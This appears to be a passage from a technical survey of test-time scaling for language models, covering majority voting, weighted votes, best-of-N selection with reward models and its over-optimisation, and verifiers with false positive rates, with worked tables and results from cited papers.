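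Brown and colleagues checked whether the extra correct answers were flukes that no judge could have distinguished from errors. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 answers, and three of the other four came from the problem with the wrong answer key. A better judge would therefore have had sound solutions to find, at least on grade-school problems. Reward models have changed since 2024, so the plateau of the two rules that used one is mainly of historical interest. The majority-vote plateau still applies because it is a mathematical property of voting.

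### Where a vote ends up

A single sample gives the answer a with probability q(a). As N grows, the share of samples that give a approaches q(a), by the law of large numbers. If one answer is more probable than every other, it therefore eventually takes a permanent lead, and the vote's accuracy on that problem tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that the limit is one half if the right answer and one wrong answer are equally probable and every other answer is less probable.

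Bay and Yearick prove that, as the number of samples grows, the average accuracy of majority voting on a benchmark tends to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. They call this limit the modal ceiling. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) notes that voting requires the correct answer to be the single most common one, while coverage only requires it to have a positive probability.

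Take a problem where 30% of samples are correct, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% are scattered over many different wrong answers:

| Samples N | Coverage | Accuracy of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | under 0.001 |

The vote improves slightly at first, because the scattered answers stop winning. After that, more samples only make the common wrong answer more certain to win. With 1,000 samples, about 300 are correct, but the system still returns a wrong answer almost every time.

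How quickly a vote settles depends mostly on the gap in probability between the two leading answers. In this example, the wrong answer's lead over the right one after N samples averages 0.1N, with a standard deviation of √(0.69N), so it takes about 190 samples for the wrong answer to be ahead 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote settles after a number of samples on the order of the "effective number of answers", 1/Σq(a)². That is about 4 here, compared with 190, so the estimate can be far off when the two leading answers are close.

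### Winning with less than half the votes

If the 40% in the example were also scattered, the correct answer would win with 30%, just as it won the vote on problem B in the first section with four samples out of ten.

Bay and Yearick measured the effect by drawing 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, while majority-vote accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed after that. The correct answer therefore won the vote on 45% of the problems, appeared but lost on 43%, and never appeared on 12%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems on which most samples were wrong.

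The 43-point gap probably overstates how much a better judge could gain, because some correct answers are likely lucky guesses. The gap is also smaller when the model is better at the task. On GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem, coverage was 1.00, and majority voting reached 0.87 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.97 for the 70B model.

Reasoning could make voting less useful if it leads a model to the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3 model, which can switch reasoning on or off without a change in weights. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, for both sizes and on all five benchmarks. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

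But reasoning also left fewer problems where a majority vote could fail, as the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled in a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

### When more votes lower the score

On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes increases. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, saw this with GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice benchmarks, including AVeriTeC, in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim. On one easy claim, the model chose the right label 67% of the time. On a hard one, it chose the right label 34% of the time and the same wrong label 56% of the time. More votes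 helped with easy claims like the first and hurt with hard ones like the second.

The simplest version has two possible answers and two groups of problems. With an odd number of votes K, the vote is right if more than K/2 samples are right, which is a binomial probability. Suppose 60% of the problems are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4:

| Votes K | Easy problems | Hard problems | Whole benchmark |
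| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 9 | 0.994 | 0.267 | 0.703 |
| 101 | practically 1 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Accuracy peaks at five votes, and with 101 votes it is lower than with a single sample. The easy problems are further from an even split, so their accuracy improves quickly and then levels off. The hard problems are closer to an even split, so their accuracy keeps falling for much longer. If the hard problems were the ones further from an even split, for example with p = 0.1 against 0.6 for the easy ones, overall accuracy would rise at high vote counts.

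Chen and colleagues derived the best number of votes for this case. If α is the share of easy problems, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on easy and hard ones, it is approximately

K = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the table, this gives 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five. However, the paper's theorem about when accuracy rises and then falls is printed with the condition on α reversed. The printed condition would make accuracy in this example rise forever.

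A fall in the average isn't the usual result. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers to every problem from each of 11 open models on four reasoning benchmarks, and they report that voting generally improves with N. But the average can improve while most problems get worse. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions:

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
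| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes many questions worse, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. If p = 0.1 and a wrong answer is the most common, voting lowers the success rate by at most 0.1, to zero. If p = 0.4 and the right answer is the most common, voting raises the success rate by up to 0.6. Much of the loss comes from questions whose success rate was already too low for a user to rely on. Both models are also weak at this benchmark, where blind guessing scores 25%.

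### Weighted votes

One remedy is to weight the votes, for example by a measure of the model's confidence. With many samples, an answer's total is proportional to q(a) times the average weight of the samples that gave it. In the example where 30% of samples are correct and 40% share a wrong answer, the correct answer wins only if its samples have an average weight more than a third higher than those of the wrong answer.

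Weighted voting can therefore choose a wrong answer even when the scores always rank right answers above wrong ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five samples. Four have the same wrong answer and a weight of 1 each, and one has the right answer and a weight of 2, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. Even exact scores don't always help, according to a theorem in *Best-of-Majority* (2025). If weights equal scores, an answer that deserves half marks beats one that deserves full marks whenever the model gives the half-mark answer more than twice as often.

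Most ways of weighting votes by a model's confidence change the results very little. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting might have a larger effect with more samples, since eight leave little room for it to change the answer.

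Other recent papers also found small effects from weighting votes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and tested it on trivia questions with 16 samples each. A plain vote scored 78.6%, a weighted vote 79.1%, and an oracle 87.2%, so weighting closed about a twentieth of the gap between the plain vote and the oracle. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.5 points, depending on how the model had been trained. The loss came from a model that stated only a few distinct levels of confidence, which made its weights nearly uninformative.

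Zhou and colleagues offer a reason for these results. In tests on five models, token probabilities were better at predicting which questions a model would get right than at identifying which of its answers to one question was right. A vote needs the second kind of information. Bahuguna found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, which was typically almost certain of its chosen option even when most of its other samples disagreed.

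Votes can also be weighted by retesting each answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a sample's reasoning short, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. If correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones, a correct answer can win with fewer original votes than a wrong one. This requires extra generation, and the second attempts can introduce answers that were not among the original N samples, so pass@N for those samples is no longer an upper limit on accuracy.

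### Adaptive votes and mixed models

Adaptive voting draws few samples when the answers agree and more when they don't. On MATH-500, Komiyama and colleagues matched the accuracy of a fixed 100-sample vote with about ten samples per problem on average. Their method stops when the leading answer is very likely to be the model's most common one, so it reaches the modal ceiling with fewer samples but can't exceed it.

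Zhou and colleagues combined both ideas, using the model's certainty early in its answers to decide how many samples to draw and its certainty near the end to weight the votes. Their method scored 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a vote over a fixed 256 samples, and generated only 17.6% as many tokens. The token saving is much more impressive than the 0.8-point gain, which varied between models.

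Raising the ceiling requires changing the answer probabilities, and mixing models is one way to do that. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer X 45% of the time, while model B gives the right answer 30% of the time and a different wrong answer Y 35% of the time. With enough samples, majority voting on either model alone picks the wrong answer. If half the samples come from each model, and A never gives Y and B never gives X, the right answer gets 35% of the votes on average, X gets 22.5% and Y gets 17.5%, so majority voting picks the right answer given enough samples.

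Komiyama and colleagues computed the best mixing weights for real models. On AIME 2025, the limit of voting was 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, but 93.3% for a mixture of the two. The gain over GPT-OSS-20B amounts to one of the contest's 30 problems, and the weights were chosen using the answers to those problems. In a fairer test, they chose the weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025. The mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

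## Choosing the highest-scored answer

Instead of taking a vote, best-of-N gives each sample a numerical score and picks the highest, so it works for programs and essays as well as for answers that can match exactly. It can also pick a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, which a vote almost never does. But the result depends on the scorer's accuracy, and scoring mistakes matter most among the few samples rated highest.

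### Scoring by the model's own probabilities

In the 2021 Codex study, Chen and colleagues scored samples by the model's own token probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation. Codex-S, the further-trained version, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% by choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability and 77.5% with an oracle choosing. Mean log-probability therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between one sample and the oracle. This comparison understates the benefit of selection, because the 37.7% was measured at temperature zero and the 100 samples were drawn at temperature 0.8, where a single sample solved only 32.2%.

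Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because log-probabilities are negative, so every extra token lowers the sum. A 20-token program with a probability of 0.8 per token has a sum of −4.5, and a 60-token program with 0.9 per token has a sum of −6.3. The short program scores higher, although the long one has a higher probability per token.

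Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the program that made the problem description most probable according to a second model. This beat choosing at random but did worse than choosing by mean log-probability, and it seemed to overfit quickly as the number of samples grew.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose each score is the sample's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all samples, the errors average zero. The winner's error does not, because a lucky error helps a sample to win:

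| Samples N | Winner's average score | Part from quality | Part from error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In general, the share of the winner's score that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this formula to reward models. The gains also slow as N grows, because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is close to √(2 log N) for large N (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026).

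More samples still help in this model, because the quality of the highest-scored answer keeps rising even as its score overstates that quality by more. Quality can fall only if the scoring errors are of a different kind.

### When a few wrong answers score highest

Suppose 30% of a model's samples for some problem are correct. The scorer ranks them above nearly all the wrong ones, but a small share t of samples are wrong in a way that earns the highest scores of all. Best-of-N then succeeds if the batch contains at least one correct sample and none of these traps, which has probability

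(1 − t)^N − (1 − t − 0.3)^N.

| Samples N | Coverage | Best-of-N, t = 1% | Best-of-N, t = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | under 0.001 | 0.37 |

When 1% of samples are traps, accuracy peaks at ten samples. Making traps ten times rarer moves the peak to only 16 or 17 samples, but accuracy then falls much more slowly.

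Both scorers do excellently on the usual test, which measures how often a scorer prefers a correct sample to a wrong one. The scorer with 1% traps does so 98.6% of the time. But the test uses typical pairs, so it doesn't show how a scorer performs at large N, where the samples are more likely to include a trap.

Accuracy can also fall without a distinct group of traps. Suppose half of the samples are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct samples, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Correct samples score higher on average, but 94% of the samples that score above 4 are wrong, and a batch of 100 contains about one sample with a score that high. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N as a competition between the highest scores of correct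 and wrong answers. It identifies four patterns in how accuracy changes with more samples, including steady improvement and eventual decline, and proves that widely varying scores for wrong answers can cause the decline when scores are normally distributed. It also derives a warning sign for oversampling that needs only the scores. The stopping method based on this sign assumes that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is unproven where wrong answers score higher on average.

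### How far selection moves the model

Best-of-N turns the model's distribution of answers into a new distribution that favours high scores. Researchers usually measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take each answer that best-of-N might return, divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability under the model, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the answers best-of-N returns. The distance is zero if selection changes nothing, and for best-of-N it is at most

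log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. This is 1.40 at N = 10 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. If every individual answer is very improbable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample and has density N·u^(N − 1) for the best of N. This density is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-N to its probability under a single sample. The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the ratio is log N − (N − 1)/N.

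Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, and the scorer always prefers the good one. The success rate is 1 − 2^(−N), which quickly approaches 1, but the distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to contain repeats, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when the model has only a few possible answers.

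The bound depends only on N, so it is the same whether the scorer prefers correct or wrong answers, and it doesn't show whether accuracy has gone up or down. It is also a weak ceiling on accuracy. With p = 0.01 and ten samples, a distance of 1.40 would allow an accuracy of about 45%, while pass@10 is only 9.6%.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable as it is in a single sample, because an answer must appear among the N samples to be chosen. This limits the damage from a bad scorer. If 1% of the model's answers are wrong but score highly, best-of-N with ten samples will choose one of them at most 10% of the time.

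Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of N samples beats one new sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 91% for N = 10, because each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest. But the same scorer that chose the best of N also determines which answer wins, so a high win rate doesn't show that the answers are correct.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as selection by a reward model becomes more extreme. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose the best of N answers from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model graded the choice.

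The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the curve for best-of-N was

gold score = d · (α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. Because the distance grows only logarithmically, this takes a very large number of samples. If the peak comes at 19 samples, the gold score is back where it started at about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted well.

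Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a system should optimise, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

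Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and the highest-scored of a thousand answers may just be very long.

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-N for a similar gain, so the distance is a poor way to compare different methods. The exact curves now matter less than their general shape, because the models are old and the gold model is only a substitute for human judgment.

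### How many samples a scorer can support

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much an imperfect scorer can cost. Their result depends on two quantities:

- ε², the scorer's mean squared error on answers drawn from the model.
- C, the coverage coefficient, which measures how rare good answers are. When answers are simply right or wrong, C is 1/p.

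If true quality lies between 0 and 1 and N is large enough relative to C, the expected shortfall from the ideal answer is, up to a constant factor, at most

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term covers the risk that the batch contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the scorer's errors. Selection makes any given answer at most N times as probable as it is in a single sample, so the scorer's mean squared error on the returned answers is at most N·ε², and its average error is at most √N·ε. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

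The best N balances the two terms and gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). In the worst case, no other N does better. No method can guarantee a shortfall below about √(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and C, the two shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01.

Best-of-N does much better if the ideal system never has to make any answer much more than C times as probable. With about C · log(1/ε) samples, the shortfall of best-of-N is then within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition. In the earlier example, if correct answers and traps score close to 1 and other wrong answers score 0, then ε² is about t. This sample count ignores constant factors but is still fairly close to the true best. It comes to about 8 for 1% traps, where the best is 10, and about 12 for 0.1% traps, where the best is 16 or 17.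 In practice, though, developers rarely know p or ε for a new problem.

Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that doesn't rely on N to limit the damage:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Give each sample a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The developer sets β, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the samples and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
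4. Return the first accepted sample, or a fresh one if none is accepted.

The highest possible weight now limits how much more probable any answer can become, and that limit depends on β instead of N. With the right β, the shortfall is about √(C·ε²), which is the best possible, and the guarantee still holds as N grows. But the right β depends on C and ε, so developers have to tune it.

They tested both methods on a small model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples and four reward models. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the model without selection:

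| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of method. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse on GSM8K than no selection. Many differences between the methods are within the margin of error, and the comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect the methods perform similarly because the answers in these tests are either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts best-of-N does well.

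*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) further supports best-of-N by proving guarantees for it when the goal is to win comparisons against other answers rather than to maximise average quality. When answers are either right or wrong, maximising average quality is a special case of that goal.

### Scoring only the frequent answers

The traps in the example do harm only because they are rare. A scorer can be badly wrong about an answer that appears once in a thousand samples without much effect on its mean squared error, but a large error on a common answer would show. *Best-of-Majority* therefore discards rare answers before it looks at the scores:

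1. Draw N samples and group those with the same final answer.
2. Compute each answer's share of the samples.
3. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold α.
4. Return the remaining answer with the highest score, or the k highest if the system may submit k answers.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The scorer's mean squared error on the model's answers is at most ε², and exactly one answer is best, with a true quality of 1 and a scoring error of ε_opt. Here C is one divided by the probability of that best answer. With α = 3/(4C), which is three-quarters of the best answer's probability, the shortfall is at most

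ε_opt + O(√(C·ε²/k)) + O(C·e^(−N/(32C))).

The last term is the risk that the observed shares cause the filter to err, and it goes to zero as N grows. The other two match a lower bound that the paper proves for every possible method, so no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. Unlike the guarantee for best-of-N, this one has no term that grows with N.

In the example with 1% traps, the threshold would be 22.5%. With 100 samples, the correct answer passes it about 95% of the time and the traps almost never do, so accuracy is about 95% instead of 37%. A threshold of 10% would work even better. But if only 2% of samples were correct, either threshold would usually discard the right answer. The theoretical threshold depends on the probability of the right answer, which is unknown when the system chooses an answer.

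The experiments used Qwen3-4B to generate answers and a 7-billion-parameter mathematical reward model to score them. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem and one submission:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | 83.6% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% |
| Best-of-Majority, five thresholds from 0.3% to 1.5% | 86.0–87.4% |

The filter recovers the accuracy that best-of-N loses by picking rare answers. Even with the best of the five thresholds, it solves at most five more problems out of 500 than a plain vote, so the evidence that it beats voting here is weak. On AIME 2024, best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority was steadier and scored higher than both best-of-N and voting from 200 samples on, though that contest has only 30 problems. The method also works only when answers can match, so it lacks one of the main advantages of scoring.

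### Judges that can solve the problem themselves

Many recent systems use a language model as the judge, which can reason about the candidates before choosing one instead of directly producing a score. The judge can also solve the problem itself, which makes its results hard to interpret. If it picks the right candidate, it may have compared the candidates well, or it may have worked out its own answer and chosen the candidate that matched.

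*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two effects for multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. A second model then processed the video again and chose among the candidates, and in a separate test it answered with the candidates hidden. On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 reasoning questions, a single sample was right 55.6% of the time, a vote 58.9% and an oracle 78.8%:

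| Judge | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Gain over the vote (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.8 |

The weakest judge gained the most from seeing the candidates, because they were much better than its own answers, but a vote among the candidates would have done better. This judge also tended to choose options near the top of the list. The two strong judges beat the vote, though they sometimes gave an answer that wasn't among the candidates. When the researchers stopped counting those answers as successes, the largest gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

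On TempCompass, another of the benchmarks, Muse Spark raised accuracy from the vote's 79.2% to 87.2%. It scored about a point higher without seeing the candidates, so the gain isn't evidence of good selection, and the sensible choice there is to use Muse Spark alone. On MLVU-Test, both strong judges did better with the candidates than without them but could not clearly beat the vote. No judge beat a vote that was already right more than about 87% of the time, though that limit is based on only two sets of candidates and may not hold elsewhere. A developer can compare the vote, the judge with candidates and the judge alone on a small graded set.

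A scorer can also fail to beat a vote on text problems. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a single attempt at MATH problems was right 30.6% of the time. With 64 samples, a vote reached 44.6%, while adding up the verifier's scores for matching answers reached 42.4%. The same verifier was more useful during generation, where using it to choose which partial solutions to continue gave 51.8%.

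### Checking whether the reasoning fits the answer

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) trains an "inverse" model to produce the reasoning when given both the question and the answer. Training penalizes the model unless it assigns a clearly higher probability to reasoning that led to correct answers than to reasoning that led to wrong ones. The model scores a new sample by computing the average log-probability of the sample's reasoning, given the question and the sample's own answer. Scoring requires no answer key and no text generation.

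Korman tested it with 32 samples per problem from Qwen3-0.6B, counting only problems with both right and wrong samples. In Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the inverse model only 3.1%. On GSM8K, accuracy was 76.5% against 75.4% for voting, a difference within the noise. Splitting the problems by whether most samples were correct shows where the gains come from:

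| Problems | Majority vote | Inverse model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 19.3% | 38.3% |

The inverse model helps where voting fails, but on GSM8K it loses almost as many answers on the easier problems as it gains on the harder ones. A Countdown answer is a whole expression that shows how the problem was solved, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Korman gives this as a main reason why the inverse model reconstructs reasoning much better on Countdown, and it probably explains the difference in selection too. Countdown also doesn't need a learned scorer, since a few lines of code can check the arithmetic exactly. The Countdown result shows that a score can find correct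 answers in the minority, but it is weak evidence about tasks that lack such a check.

### What the scorer costs

A scorer that generates no text needs only one pass over each sample. Compute per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so Korman's scorer, which is the same size as the generator, roughly doubles the compute. In the *Best-of-Majority* experiments, the 7-billion-parameter reward model used about 1.75 times as much compute to score each answer as the 4-billion-parameter generator used to generate it. Scoring still takes much less time than generating, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

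A judge that reasons also has to generate its tokens one at a time. If it is as large as the generator and writes as many tokens about each sample as the sample contains, judging takes at least as much compute as generating. With the same compute, one could generate at least twice as many samples and choose the answer by vote.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measured how long two methods took to judge 16 solutions. GenSelect, which prompts a language model to pick the best solution, took about 130 seconds, while a small trained verifier took 0.006 seconds. The verifier was also more accurate on all five mathematics benchmarks, for example 46.2% against 35.6% on AIME problems. GenSelect's language model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well have been more accurate, but it would also have needed more compute.

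## Choosing with tests that sometimes accept wrong answers

A test suite passes or fails a program without giving it a score, and some language-model judges do the same for other kinds of answers. With a verifier like this, the simplest selection rule is to return any answer it accepts. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the success rate levels off below coverage, sometimes far below it.

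### The limit on success

Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false positive rate. A system draws N samples, checks them all and returns a random accepted one. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. The success rate on one problem follows in three steps:

1. A sample is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a sample with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).
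2. The samples are independent, so the verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
3. An accepted sample is correct with probability tp/s, however many others the verifier accepts.

Multiplying the last two probabilities gives

success = (tp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to samples from several models. A system that stops at its first accepted sample has the same success rate, because the order of the samples makes no difference.

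The next table is for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones:

| Samples N | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Success, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | 0.69 | practically 1 | 0.17 |

With few samples, the system does almost as well as it would with a perfect verifier. As the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches tp/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 20 here. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, so 69% of accepted answers are correct. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so only 17% are correct. A 5% false positive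 rate is therefore tolerable on a problem the model often solves, but not on one it rarely solves. Reaching 90% on the harder problem would require a verifier that accepts only about one in 900 wrong answers.

Rejecting correct answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero and t is 0.5, the system needs about twice as many samples, but its success rate still approaches 100%. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) saw the same asymmetry when shifting attempts towards problems a model was more likely to solve. The benefit remained with a verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared with one that accepted 5% of wrong answers.

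Rejections matter more when there are few samples. With N = 1 the formula gives tp, so a verifier can't raise the success rate and may lower it. In Iyengar's data from a software agent, discarding patches that a language-model verifier rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt per issue.

An average false positive rate can also be misleading, because errors concentrated on a few problems do much less damage than the same number spread over the whole benchmark. Suppose a test suite accepts every wrong program on 5% of the problems and none on the rest. Its average f is still 5%, but if p is 0.01 and t is 1 on every problem, the limit is 95%, compared with 17% when f is 5% on every problem.

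### Flipping verdicts at random

Real verifiers have error rates that developers can only estimate, so Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, set them artificially. A model with one billion parameters answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou graded the answers correctly, flipped each verdict with a fixed probability, and used the flipped verdicts to choose an answer:

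| Selection from 32 samples | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 0.772 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |

When half the verdicts are flipped, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (t = f), so selection does no better than picking a sample at random, which was right 20.9% of the time. Majority voting is less accurate than selection with a verifier that is wrong 10% of the time, but much more accurate than selection with one that is wrong 30% of the time.

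With 10% of verdicts flipped, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.70 if p is set to its average of 0.209, well above the measured 0.531. As with pass@k, the average p is the wrong input, because many of these questions have a p close to zero, where false acceptances reduce the success rate most.

Hou also used the noisy verdicts as the reward for reinforcement learning, where they did far less harm. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection kept 57% of its possible gain, while two training runs kept 91% and 106% of theirs. A single wrong verdict can make selection fail, but training averages over thousands of them. The training comparison is rough because only one run used correct verdicts. The whole experiment used a small model, simple arithmetic problems and flips unrelated to the content of the answers.

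### Checking an answer more than once

If one check accepts a plausible wrong answer, another is likely to accept it too, so combining checks helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, requiring two checks to accept an answer would reduce a false positive rate of 5% to 0.25%, which would raise the limit for p = 0.01 from 17% to 80%.

Iyengar measured this with existing verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each check used the verdict of a randomly chosen judge, and the majority verdict decided whether to accept an answer. More checks raise the limit only if they raise t/f, so they can lower it even when they accept more correct answers. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised t from 0.931 to 0.955 but also raised f from 0.507 to 0.534, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The success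 rate hardly changed. On GPQA, nine checks cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

### When wrong answers carry a penalty

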